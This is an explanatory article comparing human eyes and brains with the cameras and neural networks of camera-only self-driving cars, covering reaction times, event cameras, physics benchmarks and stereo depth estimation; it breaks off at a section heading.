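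Miller favours the eye for seeing in the dark, while Schoettle rated it "poor" and cameras "fair". Both have good evidence. The eye's rods become extremely sensitive after enough time in real darkness, but a driver's own headlights keep them from adapting fully. Schoettle estimated that a driver using low beams can see a pedestrian only about 75 metres away, compared with a kilometre or more by day. At that range, and with the reaction times he assumed, a driver can stop in time only from speeds up to 53 miles an hour on a dry road and 37 on a wet one. People routinely drive faster than that at night, so matching the eye after dark is an undemanding standard.

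Each pixel in a car's camera has to collect enough light for its signal to stand out from the chip's electrical noise. When manufacturers fit more pixels onto a chip of the same size, each one collects less light. Gong and Zhong write that this is why car cameras detect a significantly smaller share of pedestrians at dusk. More detail in daylight therefore tends to mean less sensitivity at night, unless the chip gets bigger.

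### Speed, dirt and vibration

Karpathy's comparison of a 250-millisecond human reaction with a computer's 100 understated how much slower people are. A quarter of a second is about how long someone takes to respond to a signal they are expecting. A driver facing an unexpected hazard has to notice it, understand it and move a foot to the brake, for which Schoettle used 1.6 seconds in good conditions and 2.5 in poor ones. For an automated car he used 0.5 and 0.75 seconds, estimates based on conversations with people who knew the technology.

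At 30 miles an hour, an alert driver who takes 1.6 seconds to react covers 21 of the 25 metres to the woman at the kerb before braking, and hits her at about 26 miles an hour. A self-driving car that reacts in half a second stops more than five metres short of her. A driver already watching the kerb would take less than 1.6 seconds, but the car still has the advantage if it detects her at once.

An automated car may detect a hazard later than a human driver would. In one of Schoettle's scenarios, another car crosses an automated car's path at a junction, with both travelling at 40 miles an hour. A human driver could see the other car at least seven seconds before impact, while the automated car's lidar would detect it just under six seconds before and its cameras might do so at about five. The automated car reacted faster, but this only offset its later detection, so it and the human driver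 each had around four seconds to spare.

The cameras themselves add little delay. Driver-assistance cameras usually record 30 to 45 frames a second, according to *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (Gehrig and Scaramuzza, 2024), which leaves gaps of 22 to 33 thousandths of a second between frames. The car approaching the woman moves less than half a metre in that time. The delay becomes serious when she is half hidden or badly lit and one frame isn't enough to be sure. Gehrig and Scaramuzza put the wait for more frames at between a tenth and half a second. In half a second, the car covers nearly seven of its 12 spare metres.

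Eyes are much better than car cameras at keeping themselves clean. Eyelids wipe them with tears every few seconds, and the driver sits behind a windscreen with wipers. Tesla's front cameras are also behind the windscreen, but its side and rear cameras are exposed to spray. A raindrop on a lens a few millimetres wide blurs a large part of the picture, whereas a drop on the windscreen covers a small patch that the driver can look around. Gong and Zhong add that water-repellent coatings don't resist dirt well and that leftover drops can stop a car from finding lane markings on a wet, shiny road. A washing system like the one on Waymo's newer cars solves part of this problem.

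The eyes also stay steady when the head shakes, because the balance organs of the inner ear sense the movement and the eyes turn the opposite way within about a hundredth of a second. A camera fixed to the body of the car shakes with it. In tests that Gong and Zhong cite, driving over a bump at more than 37 miles an hour made cameras vibrate up to 30 times a second, which blurred the image and delayed automatic emergency braking. Heat and cold also shift a lens's focus, and heat makes the chip noisier, while an eye stays close to body temperature. Engineers already know how to stabilise images and control temperature, so the car's disadvantage here is mostly cost.

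### Cameras that copy the retina

Some engineers have tried to build the retina's preference for change into a chip. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and reports only when the brightness it sees has changed by more than a set proportion. The report, called an event, contains the pixel's position, the time to within a millionth of a second, and whether the light went up or down. In symbols, a pixel sends an event when

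$$p\,[L(t) - L(t - \Delta t)] > C$$

where *L* is the logarithm of the brightness, *p* is +1 for brightening and −1 for darkening, and *C* is the threshold.

The logarithm makes the pixel respond to percentage changes in light rather than absolute ones. If the threshold is a 15% change, the 20% difference between the woman's coat and the hedge triggers events at dusk as well as at noon, unless noise hides the signal. If nothing moves, the camera registers nothing, much like Troxler's unmoving eye. This can be a weakness in a car, because a vehicle ahead that keeps the same speed and distance hardly moves in the image.

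Gehrig and Scaramuzza addressed that weakness by pairing an event camera with an ordinary one running at 20 frames a second. One network analyzes each full frame as it arrives. Between frames, a second network uses events to update the detections, recalculating only the parts that a new event affects. The second network also receives information from the images, so stationary objects don't disappear.

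They tested the pair on driving recordings and scored its detections on a 100-point accuracy scale. A network that had only the last picture lost 10.8 points over the 50 milliseconds before the next one, and still lost 6.4 if it assumed that everything kept moving in a straight line. The combined system lost no accuracy over that time. It could register a change within 0.2 milliseconds, as fast as a camera taking 5,000 frames a second, while producing only 4% more data than an ordinary 45-frame car camera.

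That figure covers only the sensor's delay, not the computer's processing time. The method needs thousands of times fewer calculations than comparable ones, but on existing chips it ran only 3.7 times faster. In an easy case, even a perfect version would save the car about 0.03 seconds, which is small compared with the half-second that Schoettle allowed for its whole reaction. The benefit would be larger when it takes several frames from an ordinary camera to identify something reliably.

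Event cameras also have a reputation for seeing in the dark and in harsh light, but most of their advantage in dynamic range disappears when they are compared with car camera chips. Bendig and Schuster (2026), in *Sequence-SOD*, give event cameras a dynamic range of about 140 decibels, compared with 60 for standard cameras, and *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* has similar figures. Gong and Zhong report 120 to 140 decibels for car camera chips.

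Side-by-side recordings look more favourable to event cameras. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) describes more than 130 drives, recorded from before dawn until midnight, in which an event camera and a colour camera shared the same view through a beam splitter. In one night scene the colour image shows almost nothing, while the events still outline the vehicles. At a tunnel exit, the colour image turns white, while the events still show the shapes beyond. But the colour camera was an industrial model with a fixed aperture, so a modern car camera might have coped better. In poor light, the people labelling the recordings worked from images reconstructed from events, so they would have missed anything that only the colour camera caught.

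Glare still affects an event camera because it uses the same kind of lens. With the headlight's stray light over the scene, the woman's coat and the hedge differ in brightness by less than 2%, so a pixel with a 15% threshold would send nothing. *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera* (2025) includes real driving sequences in which street lamps set off bursts of false events whenever the car passed under one.

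Other designs borrow different features of the eye. *EPCNet* combines an event camera with an ordinary one to imitate the fovea, and Gong and Zhong describe a chip that copies the visual system's separate pathways to combine a wide dynamic range with a fast response. Few of these ideas have reached a complete driving system, but *InterFuserDVS* (2026) put an event camera into a driving agent and tested it in a setting where the agent's actions changed what it saw next. It notes that most earlier work stopped at single tasks such as detecting objects or estimating depth. Neither Tesla nor Waymo lists an event camera among the sensors on its robotaxis.

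## What does the brain do that a driving network may not?

Jim Keller, a chip designer who had worked on Tesla's driving computer, said in the 2020 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jim Keller* that "you don't have to be especially smart to drive a car". He thought the big safety problem was attention, which computers are good at. Fridman objected that people take their own vision for granted, and that drivers fill in the gaps in what they see, work out where hidden cars must be and understand the physics of the scene. Keller replied, "I think that's mostly a data problem."

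Keller and Fridman disagreed most about whether a car needs to understand other people. When someone cuts in, Keller said, a driver's brain comes up with theories about why, such as that the other person is distracted or dumb. If a car needed such theories, the systems of 2020 couldn't drive. But he thought software could treat other cars as ballistic objects whose speed and direction change with some probability. Fridman thought a car needs a model of what people are trying to do, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

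Keller and Fridman disagreed about one premise of the argument from human driving, that a network can do the brain's part. Their disagreement is about five abilities: keeping track of hidden objects, understanding the physics of a scene, reading intentions, directing attention, and learning from little practice. Even if brains are better at all five, a car might not need any of them, so whether driving requires each ability is a separate question.

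### How alike are networks and brains?

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells in the first visual area of a cat's cortex, the brain's outer layer, respond to edges rather than to spots of light. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao says in the Mindscape interview *Doris Tsao on How the Brain Turns Vision Into the World* that her field firmly believes this discovery inspired deep neural networks, which also tend to detect edges in their early layers and whole objects in their late ones.

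In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues recorded from cells in the higher visual cortex of monkeys looking at pictures of objects, and compared the recordings with the activity inside networks trained only to name objects. The better a network was at naming objects, the better its activity predicted the cells' responses. The best network accounted for about half of the variation that any model could explain. It was fitted to brain data only in a simple step that matched its units to the recorded cells.

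DiCarlo's group later turned this comparison into a ranking called Brain-Score, which grades networks on how well they predict both brain recordings and behaviour. The ranking showed that, among the most accurate networks, higher accuracy no longer reliably meant a more brain-like network. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) makes the same point.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected to judging networks by how well they predict brain responses, because a network can predict a cell's response without working as the brain does. If every picture of an aeroplane has blue sky behind it, a network that detects only the sky will predict the responses of cells that respond to aeroplanes. They wanted experiments that change one feature at a time, as psychologists do with people, and argued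 that networks account for very little of what such experiments have found. For example, many networks recognise an object by its texture or by fragments of its outline, while people go by its overall shape.

The brain's ability to recognize objects in a poor picture matters on the road. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested how well people and three well-known networks could name objects in pictures degraded in 12 ways, such as by adding noise or lowering the contrast. People did much better than the networks. Training a network on one distortion made it better than people at that distortion but helped it little with others, even when two kinds of noise looked much the same to a person.

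By 2021 the result had largely reversed. Geirhos and colleagues ran about 85,000 trials with 90 people and found that the best networks, some trained on up to a thousand times more images, beat people on most of the distortion tests. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they had no time to look again. More data had closed the gap, as Keller would have expected. But the networks and people still got different pictures wrong. A car with a network like that could be more accurate than a driver on average and still fail at something every driver finds easy.

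### Hidden objects

If the woman in the dark coat walks behind a parked van, a driver who saw her go expects her to come out at the other end. Babies under a year old already expect hidden things to go on existing. Psychologists discovered this by showing them pairs of events, one possible and one impossible, and finding that they looked longer at the impossible one.

Nobody is sure how the brain does this. Almost every connection between brain areas runs in both directions, and one theory holds that higher areas send their expectations back to lower ones to fill in information missing from the eye's signal. Tsao finds the theory beautiful, and her laboratory has spent about five years looking for evidence for it, but she says "the jury is still out".

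Researchers test networks in much the same way as babies. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network built at Meta. It trains on ordinary video with parts blanked out, and learns to predict an abstract description of the missing parts rather than the colour of every pixel. In the test, it predicts the next moments of a video, and the researchers measure how far the prediction is from what follows, an error they call surprise. Given a pair of videos, one possible and one impossible, the network passes if its error is larger for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

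V-JEPA scored 98% on a benchmark called IntPhys and 66% and 62% on two others. Networks that predict pixels and language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. V-JEPA's designers hadn't built in any concept of an object, so the result is good evidence that predicting video can teach a network some of what babies know.

But IntPhys uses simple, artificial scenes. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues at Meta then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (2025). Every scene hides something, the settings look realistic, and the camera often moves, as it would in a car. V-JEPA's score fell from 98% to 54%. The best model, a successor to V-JEPA trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 58%, while people scored 96%. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used a more generous method, training a simple classifier to find the answer in a network's internal activity. Every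 model it tested, including newer video generators, scored between about 55% and 68%.

Researchers usually average the error over the whole picture, so a network can pass because of errors that have nothing to do with the impossible event. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation becomes visible and counted only the error there. For one partly trained V-JEPA network, the two ways of scoring disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs, and 19 of those were passes only when the whole picture counted. On a test of continuous motion, counting only the marked error lowered the score of a network trained on video from children's head cameras from about 80% to 54%. It doesn't always lower the score, though, and a much larger network rose slightly on the same test, from about 68% to 73%.

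None of these networks drives a car, and a car doesn't have to learn on its own that a pedestrian hidden behind a van still exists. Engineers can write software that keeps track of her after she disappears and gradually widens the area where she might be. A network can also learn to do this if its input goes back far enough, and Tesla's input covers about 30 seconds.

Allowing for someone the car has not yet seen is harder. A careful driver slows beside a row of parked vans because a child might run out. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, a driver who takes 1.6 seconds to react can stop in time only at about 11 miles an hour or less, while a car that reacts in half a second can stop from nearly 20. Fast reactions therefore reduce the need to imagine hidden people. The car still has to learn to slow down beside parked vans, but it can do so from recordings of careful drivers, without imagining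 a child.

### The physics of a scene

V-JEPA did worst at the kinds of physics closest to a crash. Garrido and colleagues found that it was not significantly better than untrained networks at recognising physically impossible collisions or one solid object passing through another. They suspected that it was receiving too few frames per second.

In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that generate a video of what happens next from a still picture. They made 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite futures, such as a box just short of tipping off a table and the same box a few millimetres further over the edge. A model passed a pair only if it got both futures right, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 18.3%. A model can do worse than guessing because it fails the pair whenever it generates the same future for both pictures. The models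 changed their predictions about as often when a small movement made no difference as when it decided the outcome.

To find the cause, the researchers told the best model what would happen. Its score rose to 73.7%, so it could usually draw the right future when told which one to draw. A vision-language model, which looked at the same pictures but answered in words, changed its answer on 61% of the steps that mattered and only 15% of those that didn't. A coding agent that measured the picture did better still, and running its measurements through a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 predictions. The picture therefore contained the necessary information, and the physics was easy once the picture had been measured.

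This weakens the case for one way of building a driving network. The French computing agency GENCI describes a system called VaViM that learns to continue dashcam videos. The idea is that a model which predicts the road accurately must have learned the physics of moving objects and the habits of drivers. But the models that Luo and colleagues tested produce convincing predictions without that knowledge, at least where a few millimetres decide the outcome.

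It is less worrying for driving in general. Most of the physics a car needs fits in a few formulas. The car's computer can use its speed, the grip of the road and the distance to the woman to calculate whether it can stop in time. People are bad at that calculation, as their speeds at night show. The formulas don't help much when a truck's rear door swings open and its load falls out, but a human driver doesn't calculate where each box will bounce either, and braking and leaving room is usually enough.

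### Other people's intentions

John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at York University in Canada, has spent much of his career studying how people direct their attention. In *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), Rasouli and Tsotsos describe crossing a road as a negotiation in which the driver and pedestrian attend to the same thing and coordinate their actions. Pedestrians often look for eye contact or a signal before they step out, to be assured that the driver has seen them and will slow down. Their behavior also depends on the weather, the speed of the traffic and whether they are with other people.

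Rasouli and Tsotsos give three reasons why a self-driving car needs to take part in the informal signalling between road users. A car that can't read these signals holds up traffic, and it may hit someone it has misunderstood. People may also exploit it by stepping in front of it, knowing that it will stop.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Jitendra Malik*, 2020), Berkeley computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik said his Tesla had responded wrongly to a skateboarder because it couldn't predict the skateboarder's behavior, which differed from a pedestrian's. Malik thinks prediction is part of seeing, since a driver acts in the future and needs to know what will be there. But he agreed with Keller that enough data about skateboarders could in principle solve the problem, and added that the car might not make the same mistake six months later.

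Networks have become better at guessing what people will do next. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the successor to V-JEPA on videos of people working in kitchens. The next action was among its five best guesses about 40% of the time, a 44% improvement on the previous best. People have many more possible next actions in a kitchen than at a kerb, so a driving network would probably score higher, but the result shows that the task is still difficult.

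A self-driving car has to predict what people will do, and Fridman claimed that it also needs theories about them. But if one in ten people who look at a phone beside the kerb steps out without looking up, a car that has learned the proportion can slow down as a driver would, without knowing what a phone is. Learned patterns fail in situations with few examples. A driver can still reason in such situations, and on seeing a dog's lead trailing across the road can work out that an owner is likely to come running, even without having seen it happen before.

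Pedestrians can't make eye contact with a Cybercab's driver because it has none, and a better understanding of people wouldn't change that. The car can make its intentions clear in other ways, for example by starting to slow well before it needs to.

### Where to look

In Quanta Magazine's *Computers and Humans 'See' Differently. Does It Matter?*, Tsotsos said that networks couldn't do a double take as humans can. The networks he meant processed a picture once, in a series of steps, and gave an answer. A person who sees something that makes no sense looks again, and the second look often explains it. People also learn to ignore clutter, and a 2019 study by Tsotsos and collaborators found that they don't fully master this until about 17, around when many learn to drive. Because networks learn so differently, he predicted that they would stop improving.

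Networks have kept improving since then, and those that drive no longer rely on a single pass over a single picture. They process video, so they see the same object many times. *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up* reports that Nvidia has released Alpamayo 1, a driving model that works through unfamiliar situations and shows its reasoning. This reasoning is something like a double take, but it takes computing time that a car may not have in an emergency.

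Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024), in the later paper *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention*, examined four public collections of driving video that record where people looked. They added labels for what the car was doing and who had right of way. Drivers who had to give way looked towards the side windows and mirrors. People who watched the same drives on a screen in a laboratory looked nearer the middle, because they could see nothing beyond the edges of the picture. Networks that predict a driver's gaze from the picture alone don't capture such effects of the driving task accurately, partly because most of the collections mainly show cars standing still or staying in lane.

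A car doesn't need to copy these eye movements, because its cameras have no fovea to point. Tsotsos accepts this. With unlimited computing power and memory, he said, "do I need to sparsify anything? The answer is likely no."

A car's computer has limited processing power, and a driving network has to learn which parts of its input matter. Recordings of human driving are a poor guide to this, because they show that a driver braked but not that she had noticed a brake light three cars ahead.

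### Twenty hours of practice

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made the best-known argument that they lack something. In his essay *Learning From Observation*, he asks why many people can learn to drive fairly safely in 20 hours, when networks need hundreds of thousands of hours to learn by imitation and millions to learn by trial and error. His favourite example, which he gave in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, is a road beside a cliff. A teenager knows without trying it that turning towards the edge would be a bad idea, but a system that has no model of the world and learns only by trial and error would have to fall off thousands of times to learn the same thing.

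The usual reply is that the teenager has been learning for years. Malik says that 16-year-olds start driving lessons as "visual geniuses" who already know that the world has three dimensions and how people and objects usually move, so they only need to learn to control the car and deal with typical traffic situations. LeCun agrees and says the interesting question is how babies acquire that knowledge.

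Counting the years a person spends seeing before learning to drive greatly narrows the gap. Someone who is awake for 15 hours a day has been looking at the world for nearly 90,000 hours by the age of 16. A network that needs hundreds of thousands of hours of training is at least 10,000 times less efficient than a person if only 20 hours of driving lessons count, but between two and ten times less efficient if those 90,000 hours count too. Neither figure includes whatever evolution built into the brain beforehand.

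V-JEPA 2 is a rough test of the same idea. After the model had trained on a million hours of video, Assran and colleagues trained an added part on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The system could then pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. This looks a lot like the way a teenager quickly learns to control a car after years of watching, though moving objects around a table is much easier than driving.

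Networks still seem to learn less from watching than children do. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three small children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing, and three other networks, including V-JEPA 2, scored 52% to 54%. The video covered only a small part of what a child sees. Su and colleagues also suspect that seeing isn't enough, because children learn by moving and noticing how their view changes.

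LeCun has given evidence for both sides of this question. In the podcast he said that babies learn mostly by observation, since they can hardly act. In *Learning Abstractions*, his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he described eight-month-olds in high chairs who keep throwing toys on the floor to check that everything falls. That is close to Helmholtz's view that perception depends on experiment.

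Gairola (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* that LeCun repeated the 20-hour comparison in February 2026. No car yet learns to drive as a 17-year-old does, but that doesn't mean cars can't drive well. A teenager's 20 hours of practice train only one driver, while a company can copy a trained network into every car it makes, which makes enormous amounts of training data worth using.

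Efficient learning matters more in rare situations, because even a huge fleet may record only a few examples of each. Malik gives the example of a truck dropping its load. No driving instructor covers this, but a new driver can deal with it using general knowledge of how things fall. A network that learned as efficiently as a person would need fewer examples of such events, and perhaps none.

### How human drivers fail to see

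Human perception fails in ways that driving software can avoid. Investigators use the phrase "looked but failed to see" for crashes in which a driver looked towards another vehicle, usually a motorcycle or bicycle, and pulled out in front of it anyway. In 2018 the psychologist Kristen Pammer and colleagues showed 56 people photographs of ordinary driving scenes and asked them to judge whether each was safe. The last photograph contained an unexpected motorcycle or taxi. About 65% of the people shown the motorcycle didn't notice it, compared with 31% of those shown the taxi.

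This failure comes partly from the brain's ability to suppress clutter, which Tsotsos admires. A driver who is checking for cars may suppress a motorcycle as clutter. A network can also miss a motorcycle if its training data contain too few of them, but engineers can find that gap and add more examples.

Most inattention is simply looking away from the road. Researchers at Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors, recorded about a year of normal driving, and reported in 2006 that in nearly 80% of the crashes the driver had looked away from the road ahead just beforehand. Most of the crashes were minor, so the share may differ for fatal ones. Drivers also miss things while looking in the right direction. Blinks and rapid eye movements, during which the brain suppresses vision, make up 27% of the gaze data in one of the on-road collections that Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined.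 People are also slow to brake for the hazards they do see.

### Does a car have to match the brain?

Tests with hidden objects and the speed with which people learn both support the claim that human vision is more capable than the networks tested. Anyone who concludes that a car must match human vision also has to show that driving uses the extra ability, and that a car has no other way to avoid the crashes that ability helps people avoid.

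Malik came closest to making that argument. He warned of the "fallacy of the successful first step", in which engineers solve half of a vision problem in a minute and 90% in a day, but need five years for 99% and perhaps more than a lifetime for 99.99%. In 2020 he was pessimistic about fully autonomous driving in the near future because he thought that roughly 0.01% of cases would require sophisticated reasoning.

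Malik didn't define a case. If it means a mile of road, 27,000 of Waymo's 270 million driverless miles would have needed such reasoning. Either those miles are rarer than he thought or the cars got through most of them by other means. A car that can't interpret a scene can slow down, stop or request help from remote staff, and that is often enough. A car would need something closer to human understanding when stopping is dangerous, or when it has misunderstood the scene and doesn't detect the error.

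In 2026, LeCun objected that there are still no Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. That is a much higher standard than driving safely in Phoenix, and a car that had to meet it would run into far more of Malik's hard cases.

A car could also fail at things people find easy and still be safer overall. Keller thought that avoiding 80% of accidents was "super doable". If a fleet avoided 80 of every 100 crashes that human drivers would have had on the same roads, it would have to cause 80 new ones, through misunderstandings no person would have, to be as dangerous as those drivers.

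## How does a camera-only car work out distance and shape?

A camera records how much light arrives from each direction, but not how far the light has travelled. Each pixel corresponds to a straight line leading out from the lens, and the object that reflected the light could be anywhere along that line. A woman 1.65 metres tall and 25 metres away fills as much of the picture as a statue of her that is twice as tall and 50 metres away. Li and Xu (2024), in *Panoptic Perception for Autonomous Driving*, put the inability to measure depth directly first among the drawbacks of a single camera, which is cheap and captures rich colour and texture.

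A camera-only car therefore needs more information than a single picture gives. It can use a second viewpoint, a later picture, or knowledge of how big things usually are and where they usually stand.

### Two viewpoints

If a person holds up a finger and looks at it with one eye and then the other, the finger jumps sideways against the wall behind it. The nearer the finger, the bigger the jump. Two cameras mounted side by side produce the same effect, which engineers call disparity and measure in pixels. For two cameras pointing the same way, the distance is

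$$Z = \frac{f B}{d}$$

where *Z* is the distance, *B* the separation between the cameras, *d* the disparity and *f* the focal length in pixels, a measure of how strongly the lens magnifies. A focal length of 2,000 pixels gives about 35 pixels per degree in the middle of the picture, which puts it between Tesla's wide and main front cameras. With that lens and a separation of 0.3 metres, the woman at 25 metres shifts by 24 pixels between the two pictures. At 50 metres she shifts by 12 pixels, and at 100 metres by six.

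Software finds the shift by searching one picture for the patch that best matches a patch in the other, and the match is never perfect. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) differentiates the distance formula to show what a small mismatch does:

$$\Delta Z = \frac{Z^2\,\Delta d}{f B}$$

The distance error is the distance squared times the matching error, divided by the product of the focal length in pixels and the camera separation. With a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the distance error is 0.26 metres at 25 metres, about 1 metre at 50, about 4 metres at 100 and nearly 17 metres at 200. The RealSense cameras matched to about a tenth of a pixel, which would cut these errors by more than half, but the error would still quadruple whenever the distance doubled.

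Engineers can shrink the error with a longer lens or a wider separation. *Depth Sensing Beyond LiDAR Range* (2020) notes that the width of the car limits the separation to about 2 metres. At that separation the error at 200 metres would fall to 2.5 metres, but the cameras would be hard to keep aligned. If one of them turned by a hundredth of a degree, its picture would shift by a third of a pixel, more than the matching error assumed above. A car body flexing over bumps could easily turn a camera that much. A pair of cameras also becomes less precise for objects off to the side, as *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026) explains, because the separation between them looks shorter from an angle. For an object at 60 degrees, the separation is effectively halved.

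The same formula works for human eyes if the smallest difference in angle that a person can detect replaces the matching error divided by the focal length. If that angle is 20 arcseconds, a typical figure for good vision, and the eyes are 6.5 centimetres apart, the error is nearly 4 metres at 50 metres and 15 metres at 100. A quarter of a pixel at a focal length of 2,000 pixels is about 26 arcseconds, so the two cameras are slightly less precise than the eyes and do better only because they are further apart. Tesla's front cameras lose much of this advantage if they sit close together behind the windscreen. If they were 10 centimetres apart, the error would be about 3 metres at 50 metres.

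Drivers can't be relying much on the difference between what their two eyes see at motorway distances. People with sight in only one eye can get an ordinary driving licence in Britain and most of the United States, so other cues must be good enough for driving.

### Motion between pictures

A single moving camera also gets a second viewpoint a moment later. Suppose the woman is standing still 25 metres away and is 132 pixels tall in the image. Half a second later, a car doing 30 miles an hour has moved 6.7 metres closer, and she is 180 pixels tall. The car measures its speed from its wheels, and 25 metres is the only starting distance that fits both its movement and the change in her height in the image.

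This calculation fails if the object is moving too. A car ahead that keeps the same speed and the same gap doesn't change size in the image, so this method can't measure the gap. Even when both are moving, though, the rate at which an object grows in the image gives the time until they meet. If something grows by about 1% in a hundredth of a second, it is about a second away at the current closing speed, whether it is a motorcycle nearby or a lorry further off. That time is often as useful as the distance for deciding when to brake.

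Ernst Dickmanns's cars of the 1990s relied on motion in this way. Miller says they measured distance from changes in an object's size or position between pictures, and that this was reasonable when slowly overtaking another vehicle. The cars drove at up to 130 kilometres an hour and could pass other traffic. When another car cut in, though, the software needed several pictures to estimate its distance accurately, and at that speed a car covers 18 metres in half a second. The cameras were also black and white, so they couldn't distinguish the yellow lines at roadworks from the white ones underneath.

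Miller sees the same weakness in today's camera-only cars. If a car comes over a hill and there is a stopped vehicle beyond it, Miller argues, lidar can measure the distance as soon as the vehicle is in view, while a camera-only car needs time to compare pictures. But a modern network can use other cues to make a reasonable guess from the first picture.

### Size and position on the road

The first guess at distance comes mostly from the familiar sizes of objects. If a car 1.8 metres wide fills 72 pixels through a lens with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, it is 50 metres away. According to the survey *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), the error formula for this method is much like the one for two cameras, but uses the object's width in place of the distance between the cameras. The method is surprisingly precise because a car is six times as wide as the 0.3-metre camera separation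 in the earlier example. If the software misjudges the car's width in the picture by a quarter of a pixel, the distance is wrong by only 17 centimetres.

This works only if the software has the car's real width. If the car is 10% narrower than the software assumes, the estimate is out by 5 metres. The error is larger for people, whose sizes vary more. If the software mistook a child 1.2 metres tall for an adult of 1.7 metres, it would put the child 35 metres away when the true distance was 25. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour needs about 23 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking within a tenth of a second, but the software would calculate that it had about two-thirds of a second.

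The car can also estimate an object's distance from where its base appears in the image. On a flat road, the further away the object is, the closer its base is to the horizon. With a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the base of an object 50 metres away is 56 pixels below the horizon. But if the car's nose dips by half a degree under braking and the software doesn't correct for it, the same object seems to be 73 metres away. A hill ahead causes similar errors.

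A modern network usually learns these rules, along with many others that nobody has written down, from pictures with known distances. They complement the geometric cues well. Two cameras can't find matching patches on the blank white side of a lorry, but the lorry's outline still gives its distance if the network has learned how big lorries are. Geometry, in turn, may still work for kinds of object that weren't in the training pictures.

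A stored map can help too. *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that a camera-only network located objects more accurately when it had a 3D map of the street from an earlier drive, because the mapped buildings and kerbs gave it fixed distances to compare the objects with. Tesla has less use for this than Waymo does because Musk objects to detailed maps.

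### From eight videos to one scene

Networks that combine video from several cameras into a single representation of the surroundings now follow a fairly standard design. NVIDIA's *Foundation4D*, a research system published in October 2026, is a recent example.

The network first processes each picture separately. It divides a picture of 1,036 by 1,036 pixels into a grid of 74 by 74 patches. It then converts each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers, which engineers call features. The features encode things like edges, textures and parts of objects.

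The features don't need to contain distances at this stage. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving*, note that most camera systems start from networks trained to recognise what is in a photograph, which don't explicitly encode its 3D structure. They started instead from a network trained to reconstruct scenes from several photographs. It can recover the shape of a street but not its absolute size, so a model village and a real one may produce the same reconstruction. To supply the scale, they gave each patch a code for the line in space along which the camera views it, calculated from the lens and the camera's position.

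The network then uses an operation called attention to update each patch's numbers with a weighted mixture of the numbers from other patches. Comparing every patch with every other one would take a lot of computation, so both systems compare them in stages: within one picture, between cameras at the same moment, and between successive pictures from the same camera. The last two stages give the network access to the two-viewpoint and motion cues.

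The network then combines the camera images into a shared view from above. It divides the ground around the car into a grid, and each square collects features from the image patches that could show it. A lorry alongside the car may appear in three cameras, none of which shows all of it, but in the view from above it is one object in one place. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page describes networks that take video from all the cameras and output the road layout, fixed structures and 3D objects directly in this view.

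Many networks also store objects from earlier pictures. *CAM3DNet* (2026) stores 1,024 candidate objects in four groups of 256. Before it processes a new picture, it updates the position of each object in an old group by multiplying the object's velocity by the time elapsed, then corrects for the car's own movement. If the woman in the dark coat was walking left at 1.4 metres a second, the network starts its search for her 0.7 metres further left half a second later.

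An experiment in *Foundation4D* shows how much a longer stretch of video helps. With two pictures covering less than a tenth of a second, the network scored 37.0 out of 100 for detecting objects. With 32 pictures covering two seconds, it scored 47.0, and a third second added only 0.6. The network processes a whole stretch of video at once, so some of that gain probably comes from pictures taken after the moment in question, which a car on the road would not have.

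### A map of occupied space

An object-detection network can detect only the kinds of object it has learned. An occupancy network instead predicts whether each small block of space around the car contains anything. *Foundation4D* uses 20-centimetre blocks up to 100 metres ahead. It also labels what fills each block, but a car doesn't need the label to avoid hitting what's there.

Tesla presented its version in 2022. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, illustrated the idea with a UFO crashing in front of the car, which a driver would avoid without knowing what it was. Elluswamy posted that the network's predictions already helped to prevent about 40 crashes a day in which drivers mistook the accelerator for the brake. That is good evidence that the network can detect an obstacle close to the car, where all the distance cues are strongest, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a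 mattress 100 metres ahead on a motorway.

Researchers score an occupancy map by dividing the number of blocks that are full in both the prediction and the true map by the number that are full in either. On a benchmark called OpenOccupancy, one of the stronger methods that *Foundation4D* lists scored 25.5%. The measure is strict, so this is less bad than it sounds. If a network places a flat wall one block too far away, the predicted and true walls don't overlap and the score for that wall is zero, even though an error of 20 centimetres wouldn't matter to a driver. The low scores for small things are more worrying. The same method scored only 7.1% for blocks containing pedestrians.

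An occupancy network can be trained without naming objects, but it needs an accurate map to learn from. NVIDIA built its maps by combining many lidar scans from recorded drives, so a network that runs on cameras alone can have learned to judge distance largely from lidar data.

### Training the whole chain at once

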